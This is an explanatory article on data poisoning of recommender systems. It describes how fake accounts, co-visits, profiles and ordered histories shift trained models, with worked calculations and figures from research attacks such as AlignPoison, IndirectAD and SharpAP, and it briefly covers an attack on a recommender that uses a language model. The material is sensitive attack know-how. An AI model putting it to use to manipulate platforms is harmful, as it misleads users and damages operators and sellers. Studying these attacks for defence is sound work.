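# Data poisoning of recommender systems trained on users' online activity

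## How is a recommender built from what people view, like and share?

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will engage with and ranks them accordingly. Video apps, music services, online shops and social networks use recommenders to pick a few dozen items for each visitor out of millions. Most recommenders learn from an interaction log, a record of who viewed, liked, shared, skipped or bought what, and when. The operator fits a statistical model to this log, assuming that past activity predicts future activity.

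Data poisoning means supplying training data crafted to make the resulting model serve the supplier's aim. Anyone with an account can attempt it on a platform that learns from its users, because the account's activity becomes training data while the software still runs as designed. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the example of an online shop that promotes a low-quality product because accounts controlled by an attacker interacted with it. They distinguish such targeted attacks, typically by individual vendors, from attempts to worsen recommendations for everyone on a platform, which a competitor might prefer.

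### One viewing, from the phone to the log

Suppose a woman watches 40 seconds of a one-minute cooking video on her phone and taps the like button. For each action, her app sends the operator's servers a message containing her account's identifier, the video's identifier, the kind of action and the time. The servers add these messages as rows to the interaction log. Operators differ in what else they keep. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. The description of *Phoenix*, the feed's central model, shows a user's history as a sequence of posts, each with its author, the actions the user took on it and the part of the app where the user saw it.

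The training pipeline is the series of steps that turn interaction logs into a trained model and put it to use. Once the rows have passed whatever spam checks the operator applies, the pipeline converts them into training examples. Each example pairs a user's past activity and a video with the response the model should learn to predict. For instance, the input might be everything a woman had done up to Tuesday evening and the video the app showed her next, and the response would be that she watched for 40 seconds and liked it. If she swiped away another video a moment later, that makes a second example with a different response.

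Ratings, such as four stars out of five, are explicit feedback, in which people state an opinion when asked. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the operator infers an opinion, such as views, watch time, shares and purchases. Likes usually count as implicit too, because people seldom mean them as instructions to the recommender. Ratings are clearer but scarce, because most people do not bother to give them, while users generate behavioural data in every session without extra effort. A platform funded by advertising also earns its money from this behaviour, so a model that predicts it well is useful to the operator even where it captures taste poorly.

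People's behaviour is weak evidence of what they like. Forty seconds of viewing may mean that someone was interested, or that they left their phone on the kitchen counter. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a Stanford-led study found that X's feed treats outrage as interest and so fills with posts that provoke it. The log records the act but not the reason, so a viewer's row would look the same if someone had paid her to watch.

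### Three families of model

The simplest family of recommenders counts co-visitations, which are cases where the same person visits two items or where visits to both fall in the same session. The operator treats items that are often co-visited as related. If 300 of the 1,000 people who watched the cooking video also watched one about sharpening knives, the knife video becomes a candidate for the woman's feed. The operator needs to correct the raw count for popularity, because a great many people have watched the biggest hits.

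Matrix factorisation starts from a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, with nearly all the cells blank. The method gives each user and each item an embedding, a list of numbers that represents them in the model. It chooses the numbers so that multiplying a user's list by an item's list, position by position, and adding up the products gives a result close to the value in each filled cell. The same calculation then predicts values for the blank cells. Nobody assigns a meaning to the positions, but one may come to track something like "practical, hands-on videos" because that pattern helps to fit the data.

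Newer recommenders still use embeddings but compute them differently from the original method. Meta (2023) described how Instagram's Explore page learned embeddings from only the identifiers of users and posts, using Word2Vec, a language-processing algorithm that gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. A "two-tower" model extended this approach. One neural network computes the user's embedding and another computes the item's, and both can use features besides the identifier.

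Sequence models keep the order of events, which simple counting and factorisation discard. They process a person's history much as a language model processes a sentence, and predict the next action. Some generate the next item directly. *HASTE* (2026) describes a formulation in which each item has a "semantic ID", a string of four codes that reflects its content. The model generates the codes one at a time, each conditional on the user's history and the codes before it, and the probability of recommending an item is the product of the four conditional probabilities. A new cooking video may share its first codes with older ones, so the model can apply what it has already learned from their viewers.

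### What one like does to the model

Training adjusts the model's numbers until its predictions fit the log. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The gradient for a piece of data gives the direction and size of the change to the model that would reduce the loss on that data.

Suppose the woman's embedding is (1, 2) and the cooking video's is (0.5, 0.1). The model predicts 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, on a scale where 1 stands for "liked" and 0 for "ignored". She liked the video, so the prediction is 0.3 too low, and the squared-error loss is 0.3² = 0.09. The gradient for the video's two numbers is −2 × 0.3 × (1, 2) = (−0.6, −1.2). The minus signs mean that raising either number would lower the loss. The second figure is twice the first because the woman's second number is twice her first. Training takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the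 video's embedding becomes (0.53, 0.16), the prediction rises to 0.85 and the loss drops to 0.0225. A full system would also adjust the woman's embedding.

Her like also changes what other people will see, even if they do nothing themselves. The step raises the video's predicted score from 0.6 to 0.69 for a viewer with the embedding (1, 1), whose tastes are roughly similar to hers, and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.37 for a viewer at (1, −1).

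In practice, training repeats this step over a very large number of examples, often with a loss better suited to probabilities, such as cross-entropy. Many viewers' activity shapes a popular video's embedding, so one more like barely changes it, while the same like has more effect on an obscure video with few viewers.

A trained model becomes outdated as new items appear and people's habits change, so operators retrain it, either from scratch on a recent part of the log or by updating the existing model as rows come in. Retraining creates a feedback loop. The updated model ranks cooking videos higher for the woman and people like her, they watch some of those videos, and the log records their views as new evidence that they like cooking videos. Items ranked low get few views, so the log gathers little evidence that could correct their ranking. Early activity that raises an item's ranking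 can therefore keep benefiting the item for some time after the activity stops, whether or not the activity was honest.

### Current practice at X, Meta and YouTube

X offers the most detailed public view of a working recommender. X (2026) reported, in a description published with its code in May, that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the ranking. The ranking now relies instead on a transformer (the neural network design behind most language models) that uses each user's engagement history.

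When someone opens the feed, the system fetches their recent actions and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts: recent ones from followed accounts, and others found by a two-tower search across posts by strangers. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and those from blocked authors. For each remaining post, the transformer estimates the probability of fifteen kinds of action, including liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, lingering, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. After some adjustments for variety, the highest-scoring posts fill the feed.

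The small version of the model that X released for outsiders to run has embedding tables that represent users, posts and authors by identifier. It therefore learns almost entirely from the interaction log, and its information about a post comes largely from how people acted on that post and on the author's other posts.

X did not publish the weights until a fuller release on 13 August 2026. The table lists the main ones, as reported in Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) and the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

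| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

For example, if a viewer has a 0.10 probability of liking a post, a 0.01 probability of replying to it and a 0.0001 probability of reporting it, these three terms contribute 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234 = 0.0766 to the score. Early readers of the code concluded that a single report cancels out 468 likes. According to Antipov, X added a clarification the next day that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less probable than likes, so without a large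 weight they would barely affect the score.

Fake likes don't add to a post's score directly. They can affect it only through the log, by changing what the model predicts other people will do. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* says that the formula also deducts no fixed amount for each report, but that coordinated reporting could still affect training, or moderation systems outside the formula. According to Antipov, X wrote in its code comments that a reaction mainly influences recommendations to people who behave similarly, as in the small example above. X also counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have much less effect.

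The signals a recommender uses, and the weights it gives them, keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who read successive releases with help from the AI model Claude, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 more than three months later, and that a like was weighted at 0.708 by then. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk, who owns X, said in October that the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading. Such a change alters which activity would be worth faking, since a script can leave a post open about as easily as it can tap a button.

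According to the *Phoenix* description, X's production model is "trained continuously on real-time data", and the public version is a frozen snapshot from that process. New activity can therefore influence the model without waiting for a periodic rebuild, though X does not specify the delay. Other systems may not retrain all at once. Meta (2026) describes retrieval systems in which the model of the user, the index of items and the filtering rules each update on their own schedule, so a new user model may for a while search an index built with an older one. Activity logged on a given day could then affect one component well before another.

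*IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, reports that Google uses semantic IDs, a richer description of each item, as input features in YouTube's ranking model, and that Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have done the same in their own ranking systems. The gains include better recommendations for items with little history and more stable embeddings. A model with these features depends somewhat less on a new video's few early viewers, but it still learns from logged behaviour how viewers respond to videos of that type.

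### Who holds the data

On the large platforms, one operator collects all users' raw activity data and trains the model itself. The main alternative is federated learning, in which the data stay on users' devices and only model updates go to a server.

Because the operator collects the data centrally, outsiders see only part of the system, even when the operator is fairly open. When X published an earlier version of its code in January 2026, heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that the company had not disclosed which interactions it trained on, or from what period. The August release added the training code and synthetic data for trying it out. Outside researchers can therefore study how X turns an interaction log into a model, but they don't have the log itself, and someone planning to poison the model is in much the same position.

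Wang and colleagues describe training as a search for the model parameters that give the lowest loss over the operator's dataset. When some accounts are malicious, their interactions join that dataset, and the search runs over genuine and crafted interactions together.

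## How does false activity change what is recommended?

The interaction log doesn't record why anyone watched a video, so false activity changes a recommender through the same calculations as genuine activity. To influence a model that counts co-visits, an attacker has to fabricate pairs of visits. Matrix factorisation requires profiles that resemble those of real people, and a sequence model requires events in a particular order. The fabricated activity usually comes from fake profiles, which are accounts that exist only to put it in the training data.

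Most research is about promotion, in which the attacker wants the platform to recommend an item to more people. Demotion is the opposite, and a seller might use it against a competitor's product. General degradation means making recommendations worse for everyone.

*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes poisoning from profile pollution, in which the attacker tampers with a real person's history. For example, a malicious web page might make the person's browser request certain videos in the background. Profile pollution changes the model's input for that one person, while poisoning changes the model itself and so can affect people the attacker has had no contact with.

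### Fake co-visits

The way an operator corrects co-visit counts for popularity affects how easily someone can manipulate them. Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, a paper from 2017, give a common form of the similarity score between items i and j:

sᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / √(wᵢ × wⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of co-visits, and wᵢ and wⱼ are the total visits to items i and j. The site shows the highest-scoring items beside item i.

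Suppose video A has 10,000 visits. A rival video, B, has 2,500 visits and 500 co-visits with A, so its score is 500 / √(10,000 × 2,500) = 0.10. The target, T, has 100 visits and no co-visits with A, so its score is zero. An attacker then adds 162 fake co-visits of A and T, the fewest that will put T ahead of B. A now has 10,162 visits and T has 262, so T's score rises to 162 / √(10,162 × 262), or about 0.0993. B's score falls to about 0.0992 because A has more visits. If B held the last place in the list beside A, T now has that place, and everyone who opens A sees it.

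Without the division, T would have needed 501 co-visits to beat B's 500. The division keeps the most popular items from appearing in every list, but it also gives a few co-visits a lot of weight when an item has few other visits. After the attack, 62% of T's visits are co-visits with A, compared with 20% of B's. If T had started with 10,000 visits, again none of them with A, it would have needed 1,052 fake co-visits to pass B.

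A stronger correction makes obscure items even easier to promote. According to Yang and colleagues, the square-root form corresponds to Amazon's published method, while YouTube's 2010 system divided by wᵢ × wⱼ without the square root. Under YouTube's formula, the original T would pass B after 26 fake co-visits.

YouTube's system limited this problem by leaving out items whose visits fell below a minimum. With a minimum of 500, T would need 400 more visits before it could appear, however weak its rivals were. Fake visits count towards the minimum, so the rule makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. The rule also keeps out legitimate new videos until they get enough visits some other way.

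An attacker with a limited number of fake co-visits has to choose which items the target should appear beside. Yang and colleagues call these anchor items. For each possible anchor, the attacker considers its share of the site's traffic and the smallest number of fake co-visits that would get the target into its list. Popular anchors bring more viewers but usually require more fake co-visits, because the items already in their lists have many co-visits. The attacker therefore looks for the set of anchors with the greatest total share of traffic that doesn't require more fake co-visits than the limit allows.

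In simulations with 100,000 items, this method gave the target more exposure than choosing the most popular anchors first or choosing anchors at random. An attacker who saw only the public recommendation lists, and had to estimate everything else, still achieved almost a third of the exposure available to one who knew all the counts. The method was also tested on YouTube and other working services.

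### Random, average and bandwagon profiles

Research on fake profiles began with an older type of recommender, which predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. A fake profile influences such a system by resembling the people whose recommendations the attacker wants to change.

*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, a 2005 workshop paper by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, gives an example with an invented reader, Alice, and an attacker, Eve, who wants to promote her book. The genuine user most similar to Alice rated the book 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the system predicts that Alice will dislike it. Eve then adds a profile that copies Alice's ratings exactly and rates the book 1. This profile becomes Alice's closest match, so the predicted rating rises from 0 to 1.

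Attackers seldom know one person's ratings so precisely. The early literature therefore describes several ways to choose ratings for the filler items, the other items that a fake profile rates to look genuine:

- A random profile has ratings scattered around the average for the whole site.
- An average profile has ratings scattered around each item's own average, which many sites display.
- A bandwagon profile includes very popular items, so that it has something in common with almost everyone.

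In a promotion attack, each of these profiles also gives the target item the highest possible rating.

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested random and average profiles on about a million film ratings from 7,463 users of the website MovieLens. With a method that compares users, 100 average profiles raised the target films' predicted ratings by 1.3 points on a five-point scale, and 100 random profiles raised them by 0.83. With a method that compares items, the increases were only 0.47 and 0.07. Burke and colleagues explain that an attacker controls every rating in a fake user's profile, but can only add ratings to an item that already has genuine ones.

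### Pulling an embedding towards genuine users

In matrix factorisation, training looks for the embeddings that minimise

Σ (Rᵢⱼ − Uᵢ · Vⱼ)² + λ (Σ‖Uᵢ‖² + Σ‖Vⱼ‖²)

In the first part, Rᵢⱼ is user i's rating of item j, and Uᵢ · Vⱼ is the model's prediction from their embeddings. The sum runs over the filled cells of the table. The second part penalises large numbers in the embeddings so the model doesn't fit a few ratings too closely, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most of this research uses star ratings, but a like or a completed view can fill a cell in much the same way.

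Fake profiles add rows to the table, and so add terms to the first sum. When the woman in the earlier example liked the cooking video, training moved the video's embedding in the direction of hers. A fake profile's top rating for the target moves the target's embedding in the same way, and the profile's filler items determine its own embedding. If the profile rates the things that a group of genuine users likes, its embedding ends up close to theirs, so its top rating pulls the target's embedding towards the whole group.

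Shams and Leith (2023), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, tested separately how false ratings affect user and item embeddings. They first kept the item embeddings fixed and recalculated the user embeddings. The genuine users' embeddings did not change, because each depends only on that user's own ratings and the item embeddings. They then kept the user embeddings fixed and recalculated the item embeddings. The target item's embedding changed, because it depends on the ratings of everyone who has rated the item, including the fake users.

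A small example shows why fake ratings have the most effect on items with few genuine ratings. Suppose that each embedding is a single number, that everyone in the group has the number 1, and that λ is 1. The best number for an item is then the sum of its ratings divided by the number of ratings plus one. An item with five genuine ratings of 2 has the number 10/6, so the predicted rating for the group is 1.67. Ten fake profiles that rate it 5 raise the prediction to 60/16, or 3.75. If the item had 100 genuine ratings of 2, the same ten profiles would raise the prediction only from 1.98 to 2.25.

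Shams and Leith proved that a growing number of genuine ratings is guaranteed to protect an item within a group only if the ratings come from that group. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the attacker wants to reach a group at (1, 0), and the item's 100 genuine ratings all come from people at (0, 1). Those ratings determine only the item's second number. Ten fake profiles at (1, 0) can therefore raise the first number, and with it the group's predicted rating, from 0 to 4.55. So a film that is well known to one audience may still be easy to promote to another.

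In the real film and book ratings that Shams and Leith used, the embeddings of different user groups had many features in common, so an attack on one group also shifted the targeted item's predicted rating in others, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. The attack needed little information. The attacker knew each group's average ratings and chose filler items that the intended group rated highly and consistently, which put at least 90% of the fake profiles into that group.

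### Optimising around the platform's own training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, replaced such rules of thumb with an optimisation problem. Let G be the genuine ratings, F the fake ones, and Θ(F) the model that results from training on both. The problem has two levels:

Θ(F) = the model with the lowest training loss on G and F together

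Best F = the fake ratings that maximise R(Θ(F))

R is the attacker's utility, which measures how well the model's predictions for genuine users serve the attacker. The attacker can add only a limited number of profiles, each profile can rate only a limited number of items, and each rating must lie within the permitted range. The optimisation has to include the platform's own training because the attacker can't tell how good a set of fake ratings is without working out what model the platform would learn from it.

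To solve the problem, Li and colleagues start with random fake ratings and train the model on the combined data. They calculate how a small change in each fake rating would alter the utility and adjust the ratings accordingly, moving any out-of-range ratings to the nearest limit. They then retrain the model and repeat the process until the fake ratings settle.

The difficult step is to calculate the effect of a rating that acts only through training. When training has finished, no small change to an embedding can reduce the loss any further. This gives an equation that links each embedding to the ratings, and from it the authors derive an approximate answer. If a fake profile with the embedding U raises its rating of item j by one point, the item's embedding moves by

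(λI + Σ UᵢUᵢᵀ)⁻¹ U

The sum covers everyone who has rated the item, and I is the identity matrix. An item with more raters has a larger sum, so it moves less. In the one-number example, with five genuine ratings and ten fake ones, an extra point from one fake profile moves the item by 1/16.

In tests on MovieLens data with 138,000 users, the optimised profiles rated randomly chosen films, whereas genuine users concentrate on popular ones, so a simple statistical test could tell them apart. A second version of the method keeps the fake ratings close to the pattern of genuine ones. The same test could no longer distinguish these profiles, though this makes the attack somewhat less effective. Both versions did better than profiles with films and ratings picked uniformly at random.

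That is a weak standard of comparison, since even the average profiles of 2004 use more information. Shams and Leith argue that some later optimised attacks barely improve on average profiles. In one case they mention, the attacker designed profiles against a graph-based recommender, but the target used matrix factorisation. A graph-based recommender follows random paths along the links between users and items, and recommends the items these paths reach most often. Fang and colleagues found that their optimised profiles clearly outperformed older attacks when the target was graph-based. Optimisation therefore seems to help an attacker most when they know what kind of model the platform uses.

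Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and the genuine ratings. They chose this worst case to test how vulnerable the models are, but few outsiders know that much. In *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020), attackers instead train a surrogate, their own stand-in for the platform's model, and design the fake profiles against it. The attack then succeeds only to the extent that the two models respond similarly to the fake profiles.

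Solving both levels takes a lot of computation, because the surrogate has to change along with the fake data. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review, describes a faster approach, which treats the model as fixed while the attacker designs the data, although training on that data will change the model. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) also reduces computation, using influence functions to estimate how a training record affects a model's predictions without retraining the model.

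### Order and context in sequence models

A sequence model uses the order of events, so an attacker can try to make it associate the target with a particular situation, such as when a user has just viewed a popular product.

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, October 2026) studied this kind of attack on generative recommenders, which produce an item's semantic ID one code at a time. At each step, the model keeps only the most probable partial strings of codes, so an item can reach the final list only if its codes are probable from the first one onwards.

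Each fake history in AlignPoison starts with one or two items, followed by a popular item that acts as the trigger, and ends with the target item. After retraining, the model should recommend the target to genuine users whose latest interaction was with the trigger.

The tests of the attack used two Amazon datasets, covering industrial and office products, and the short-video dataset MicroLens. The targets came from the least popular fifth of the items, and the triggers from the 20 most popular. Every test history ended with the trigger. Lift is the change, in percentage points, in the share of test histories for which the target appears in the top 10 recommendations. The table compares the lift from AlignPoison with the lift from fake histories that begin with random items.

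| Dataset | Fake share of training histories | Random items, then target | Random items, trigger, target | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Industrial | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

The trigger accounts for most of the effect. Both kinds of random history contained the target equally often, but without the trigger they hardly changed the recommendations. When the trigger always comes before the target, every fake history reinforces the same association between them, whereas a target that follows many unrelated items gives the model no consistent context to learn from.

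AlignPoison improves on this by choosing the prefix. The attacker sends short histories to the recommender and looks at what it returns. The method scores a prefix highly if the recommender already ranks the trigger highly after it and if its items often appear in recommendations. Genuine users are more likely to have histories of this kind, so the association should take effect more often. The attacker then spreads the fake histories over many prefixes, using more for those that score well. On the office data, with a 0.5% share of fake histories, using both criteria gave a lift of 16.6 points in the top 3, compared with 11.2 for ranking alone and 4.8 for popularity alone.

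In one of the paper's examples, a customer had bought cutting oil, an angle gauge and a digital caliper (the trigger). The attack moved the target, a metal clamp, from outside the model's top 50 suggestions for this customer to first place.

A well-chosen prefix nearly doubled the lift on the industrial data when fake histories made up 0.5% of the total. It made almost no difference on the office data at 1%, where random prefixes did slightly better for the top 5. The figures apply only to people who have just interacted with the trigger, so a lift of 52.4 points doesn't mean that half of all customers would see the clamp.

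The experiments were small, with fewer than 40,000 training interactions in each dataset. They also assumed that the attacker could submit invented histories and see the resulting recommendations, which ordinary shopping and video apps don't directly allow. An attacker with this access needs few queries. On MicroLens, 100 queries gave a lift of 22.5 points, compared with 23.2 when the attacker examined every candidate prefix.

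*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a related attack on recommenders that use a language model to process item titles. The attacker rewrites the target item's title so that the model is more likely to recommend it. This is often not enough for an item with a short history, so the attacker also adds fake sequences of user activity that place the target next to popular items and items that the model readily recommends. This resembles the older bandwagon attack, except that each sequence must also follow a plausible order.

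### Demotion and general degradation

On a site with ratings, an attacker can demote an item directly by giving it the lowest score. In Lam and Riedl's tests, 100 average profiles reduced the target films' appearances in users' top 40 lists by 75% with the method that compares users and 71% with the method that compares items. Random profiles were unreliable, and 100 of them intended to demote the films increased their appearances by 333% with the method that compares items.

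An attacker can't demote an item directly through co-visits, because they can't delete visits that have already happened. Yang and colleagues therefore treat demotion as the promotion of other items. To push the third item out of a list of five, the attacker has to lift the items ranked fourth, fifth and sixth above it, so demotion takes more fake co-visits than promotion. Attackers may be able to demote items more directly on platforms that learn from negative reactions, as X does from mutes and reports, but there are limits. For example, X counts only reactions from the home feed.

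Li and colleagues show that the same optimisation can serve any of these aims if the utility R is changed. For promotion, R is the sum of the target item's predicted ratings across genuine users, and for demotion it is the negative of that sum. For general degradation, R is the sum of the squared changes in all predictions for items that people haven't yet rated. An attacker can also combine the two measures, for instance by rewarding higher predicted ratings for the target and penalising changes to all other predictions, which Li and colleagues describe as leaving a "light trace".

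Promoting an item often has little effect on a system's overall performance, even when the attacker makes no special effort to limit that effect. Zhang and colleagues found that overall recommendation quality stayed stable on both Amazon datasets after their attack and fell slightly on MicroLens. In Lam and Riedl's tests of the user-based method, adding 100 average profiles made the target films appear about 20 times as often in top-40 lists, while the system's average prediction error rose by only 0.019 points on the five-point scale.

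## How many accounts does it take?

Researchers usually give the size of an attack as a poisoning ratio, the number of fake profiles as a share of the users in the training data. Twenty fake profiles among 20,000 users is a ratio of 0.1%. They usually measure success by the hit ratio (HR), the share of genuine users whose top recommendations include the target item. HR@20, for example, covers the top 20 places. A hit means the item was on the list, whether or not the user looked at it. If recommendations were chosen at random from a catalogue of 20,000 items, each item would have an HR@20 of about 0.1%.

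### The 1% assumption

Many people doubt that poisoning is practical because they believe an attacker needs accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *IndirectAD* that this would mean 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users, and that so many accounts are hard to register and run.

Estimates of how many accounts an attack takes reflect how researchers set up their experiments more than any proof. Lam and Riedl's 100 fake profiles in 2004 equalled 1.3% of their 7,463 users, and later studies often tested numbers of fake profiles equal to 1% to 5% of users. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) used 5% for its main results. On MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings from about 6,000 people, some 300 fake profiles gave randomly chosen films a hit ratio of 0.99%, 1.2 times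 that of the best older attack. An attacker who knew only 30% of the ratings still reached 0.92%.

A year earlier, *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* reported large effects below 1%. Its attack, S-attack, finds the genuine users who most influence the predictions for the target item, and designs fake profiles to put the item in those users' top ten. Each fake profile rates the target and up to 20 other items. The table shows the results against matrix factorisation on data from the review site Yelp (11,534 users) and Amazon's digital music ratings (8,844 users).

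| Poisoning ratio | Fake profiles, Yelp | HR@10, Yelp | Fake profiles, music | HR@10, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.15% | 0 | 0.17% |
| 0.3% | 35 | 6.4% | 27 | 5.4% |
| 0.5% | 58 | 22.6% | 44 | 15.2% |
| 1% | 115 | 44.2% | 88 | 25.7% |
| 3% | 346 | 54.3% | 265 | 41.7% |
| 5% | 577 | 68.1% | 442 | 60.2% |

These percentages are less surprising given the number of genuine ratings. The average item in the Yelp data had only 20 ratings, and the 58 fake profiles gave the target nearly three times that many top ratings. The average film in MovieLens-1M has more than 200, which may partly explain why Huang and colleagues needed so many more profiles for a much smaller effect.

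The attacker in these tests also knew every rating and setting of the recommender, and the operator did nothing to stop the attack. When a detector removed suspicious profiles before training, the hit ratio on Yelp at 0.5% fell from 22.6% to 4.7%. With twice as many fake profiles, it was 18.3%.

### Promoting one item through another

Mao and colleagues designed IndirectAD to reduce the number of accounts an attacker needs when the target item doesn't suit the intended audience. Suppose a publisher wants readers of crime novels to see a gardening book. The book's embedding is far from theirs, and a few fake profiles won't move it close enough. IndirectAD adds a second item, the trigger, which these readers would accept more readily, such as a little-known crime novel. The fake profiles contain both books. As the model learns to recommend the novel to crime readers, it also learns that the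 gardening book goes with the novel. Unlike the trigger in AlignPoison, the novel doesn't have to be the last thing a reader looked at.

The attacker begins by training a substitute model on data from some of the platform's users. For each possible trigger, they run one round of optimisation on fake data that promotes it, and record how much the attack's loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger. The attacker then creates fake profiles with random items, adds the trigger and the target to each, and adjusts the profiles to minimise

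0.5 × (loss for the target) + 0.5 × (loss for the trigger)

Here a lower loss means the model recommends the item more strongly to the intended audience. The attacker makes 50 rounds of adjustments and retrains the substitute model in each round.

Mao and colleagues tested this on books and art supplies from Amazon, games from the Steam store, and MovieLens-1M. They compared it with an attack from *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang and colleagues, 2020). The table gives HR@20 against WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation for implicit feedback. The attacker had data on half of the users. For each dataset, the larger number of profiles is 0.1% of that half and the smaller is 0.05%.

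| Dataset | Fake profiles | No attack | Attack from 2020 | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Books | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Arts | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Arts | 4 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Steam | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| Steam | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens-1M | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |
| MovieLens-1M | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

The results for books cover only one cluster of readers with similar tastes. Hit ratios of 1.14% and 0.38% would correspond to 12 and 4 people in a cluster of about 1,050. When the attacker targeted a random third of the users, the hit ratio was 0.40% with ten profiles and 0.01% with five. Mao and colleagues explain that a trigger works best when the targeted users have something in common.

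Even in a cluster, the attack reached only a few people. In another test on the books data, the hit ratio was 0.95%, but the target ranked about 19,670th on average in a catalogue of 20,679.

The hit ratio also depended on the choice of trigger. When the attacker simply picked an item that already ranked higher with the cluster than with other users, the hit ratio was 0.53% with ten profiles and 0.10% with five.

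The MovieLens results are harder to interpret because the two figures without any attack differ by 0.47 points, more than the 0.38 points IndirectAD gained with a single profile.

### From a percentage to a million users

On a platform with a million users, a ratio of 0.1% means 1,000 accounts and 0.05% means 500. If a cluster again contained a tenth of the users and the hit ratios for books stayed the same, 1,000 accounts would put the target in the top 20 recommendations for about 1,140 people, and 500 accounts would do so for about 380. Each fake account would reach roughly one person, so an attacker who had to pay for accounts might do better to buy advertising. S-attack reached far more people per account on Yelp, where 58 profiles put the target in the top ten for about 2,600 people, or 45 per profile.

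There is no strong reason to expect the hit ratio to stay the same as a platform grows, because the share of users an attacker controls doesn't determine the attack's effect. If a platform that uses matrix factorisation becomes 100 times larger and its items receive 100 times as many genuine ratings, an attacker needs about 100 times as many profiles to shift an item's embedding by the same amount. But a new video with five views has little genuine activity to outweigh, however many people use the platform. It still has to outrank other videos to reach anyone's top 20, and larger platforms usually have more videos.

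### A single fake profile

In *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023), Chengzhi Huang, who is not the lead author of the 2021 paper, tested the smallest possible attack, which adds just one fake user. The method, SUI-Attack, treats the ratings as a graph that links users to items. It chooses up to 50 items to link to the fake user, mostly ones also rated by genuine users who rated the target item.

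The three datasets had between 1,208 and 2,928 users, so one profile was between 0.03% and 0.08% of the total. On the smallest, a set of ratings for tools and home improvement products, the hit ratio (HR@50) ranged from 0.7% to 63.6% depending on the recommender. In most cases, the single profile achieved more than half the hit ratio of the best attack with 50 profiles.

It is hard to tell how much of this the fake profile caused, because Huang's main results don't include hit ratios without an attack. With one neural recommender, SUI-Attack had a hit ratio of 48.1% on the tools data, but a single profile of random items reached 30.1%. The target items were probably in many people's top 50 before the attack.

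The datasets were also so sparse that one profile could matter. Items in the tools data had about three ratings each on average. In another dataset, which covered car products, the average user had rated seven items, so a fake profile with 50 ratings was about seven times as active. Counting accounts can therefore understate how much false activity an attack adds.

### Attacking an unknown model

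Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, measured how much weaker an attack becomes when the platform's model differs from the attacker's surrogate. They ran Tang and colleagues' attack with WRMF as the surrogate, adding 1% fake users to MovieLens-1M. When the platform also used WRMF, the attack raised HR@10 by 32% of its original value. When the platform used one of three other kinds of recommender, the increase was 16% to 22%.

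Xie and colleagues designed their own method, SharpAP, to make the fake profiles less dependent on the surrogate. After each round of training, it finds the small change to the surrogate's parameters that would most weaken the attack, then improves the fake profiles against this altered model. Xie and colleagues prove that this helps if the platform's parameters are close to the surrogate's, but an attacker can't check whether they are.

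Adding SharpAP to the older attack made it more effective in the experiments. Each attack promoted five items at once, and HR@20 measured the share of people who had at least one of the five in their top 20 recommendations. On MovieLens-1M with BPR, a recommender that learns from pairs of items, HR@20 was 2.9% without an attack, 3.3% with the older attack and 4.3% with SharpAP added.

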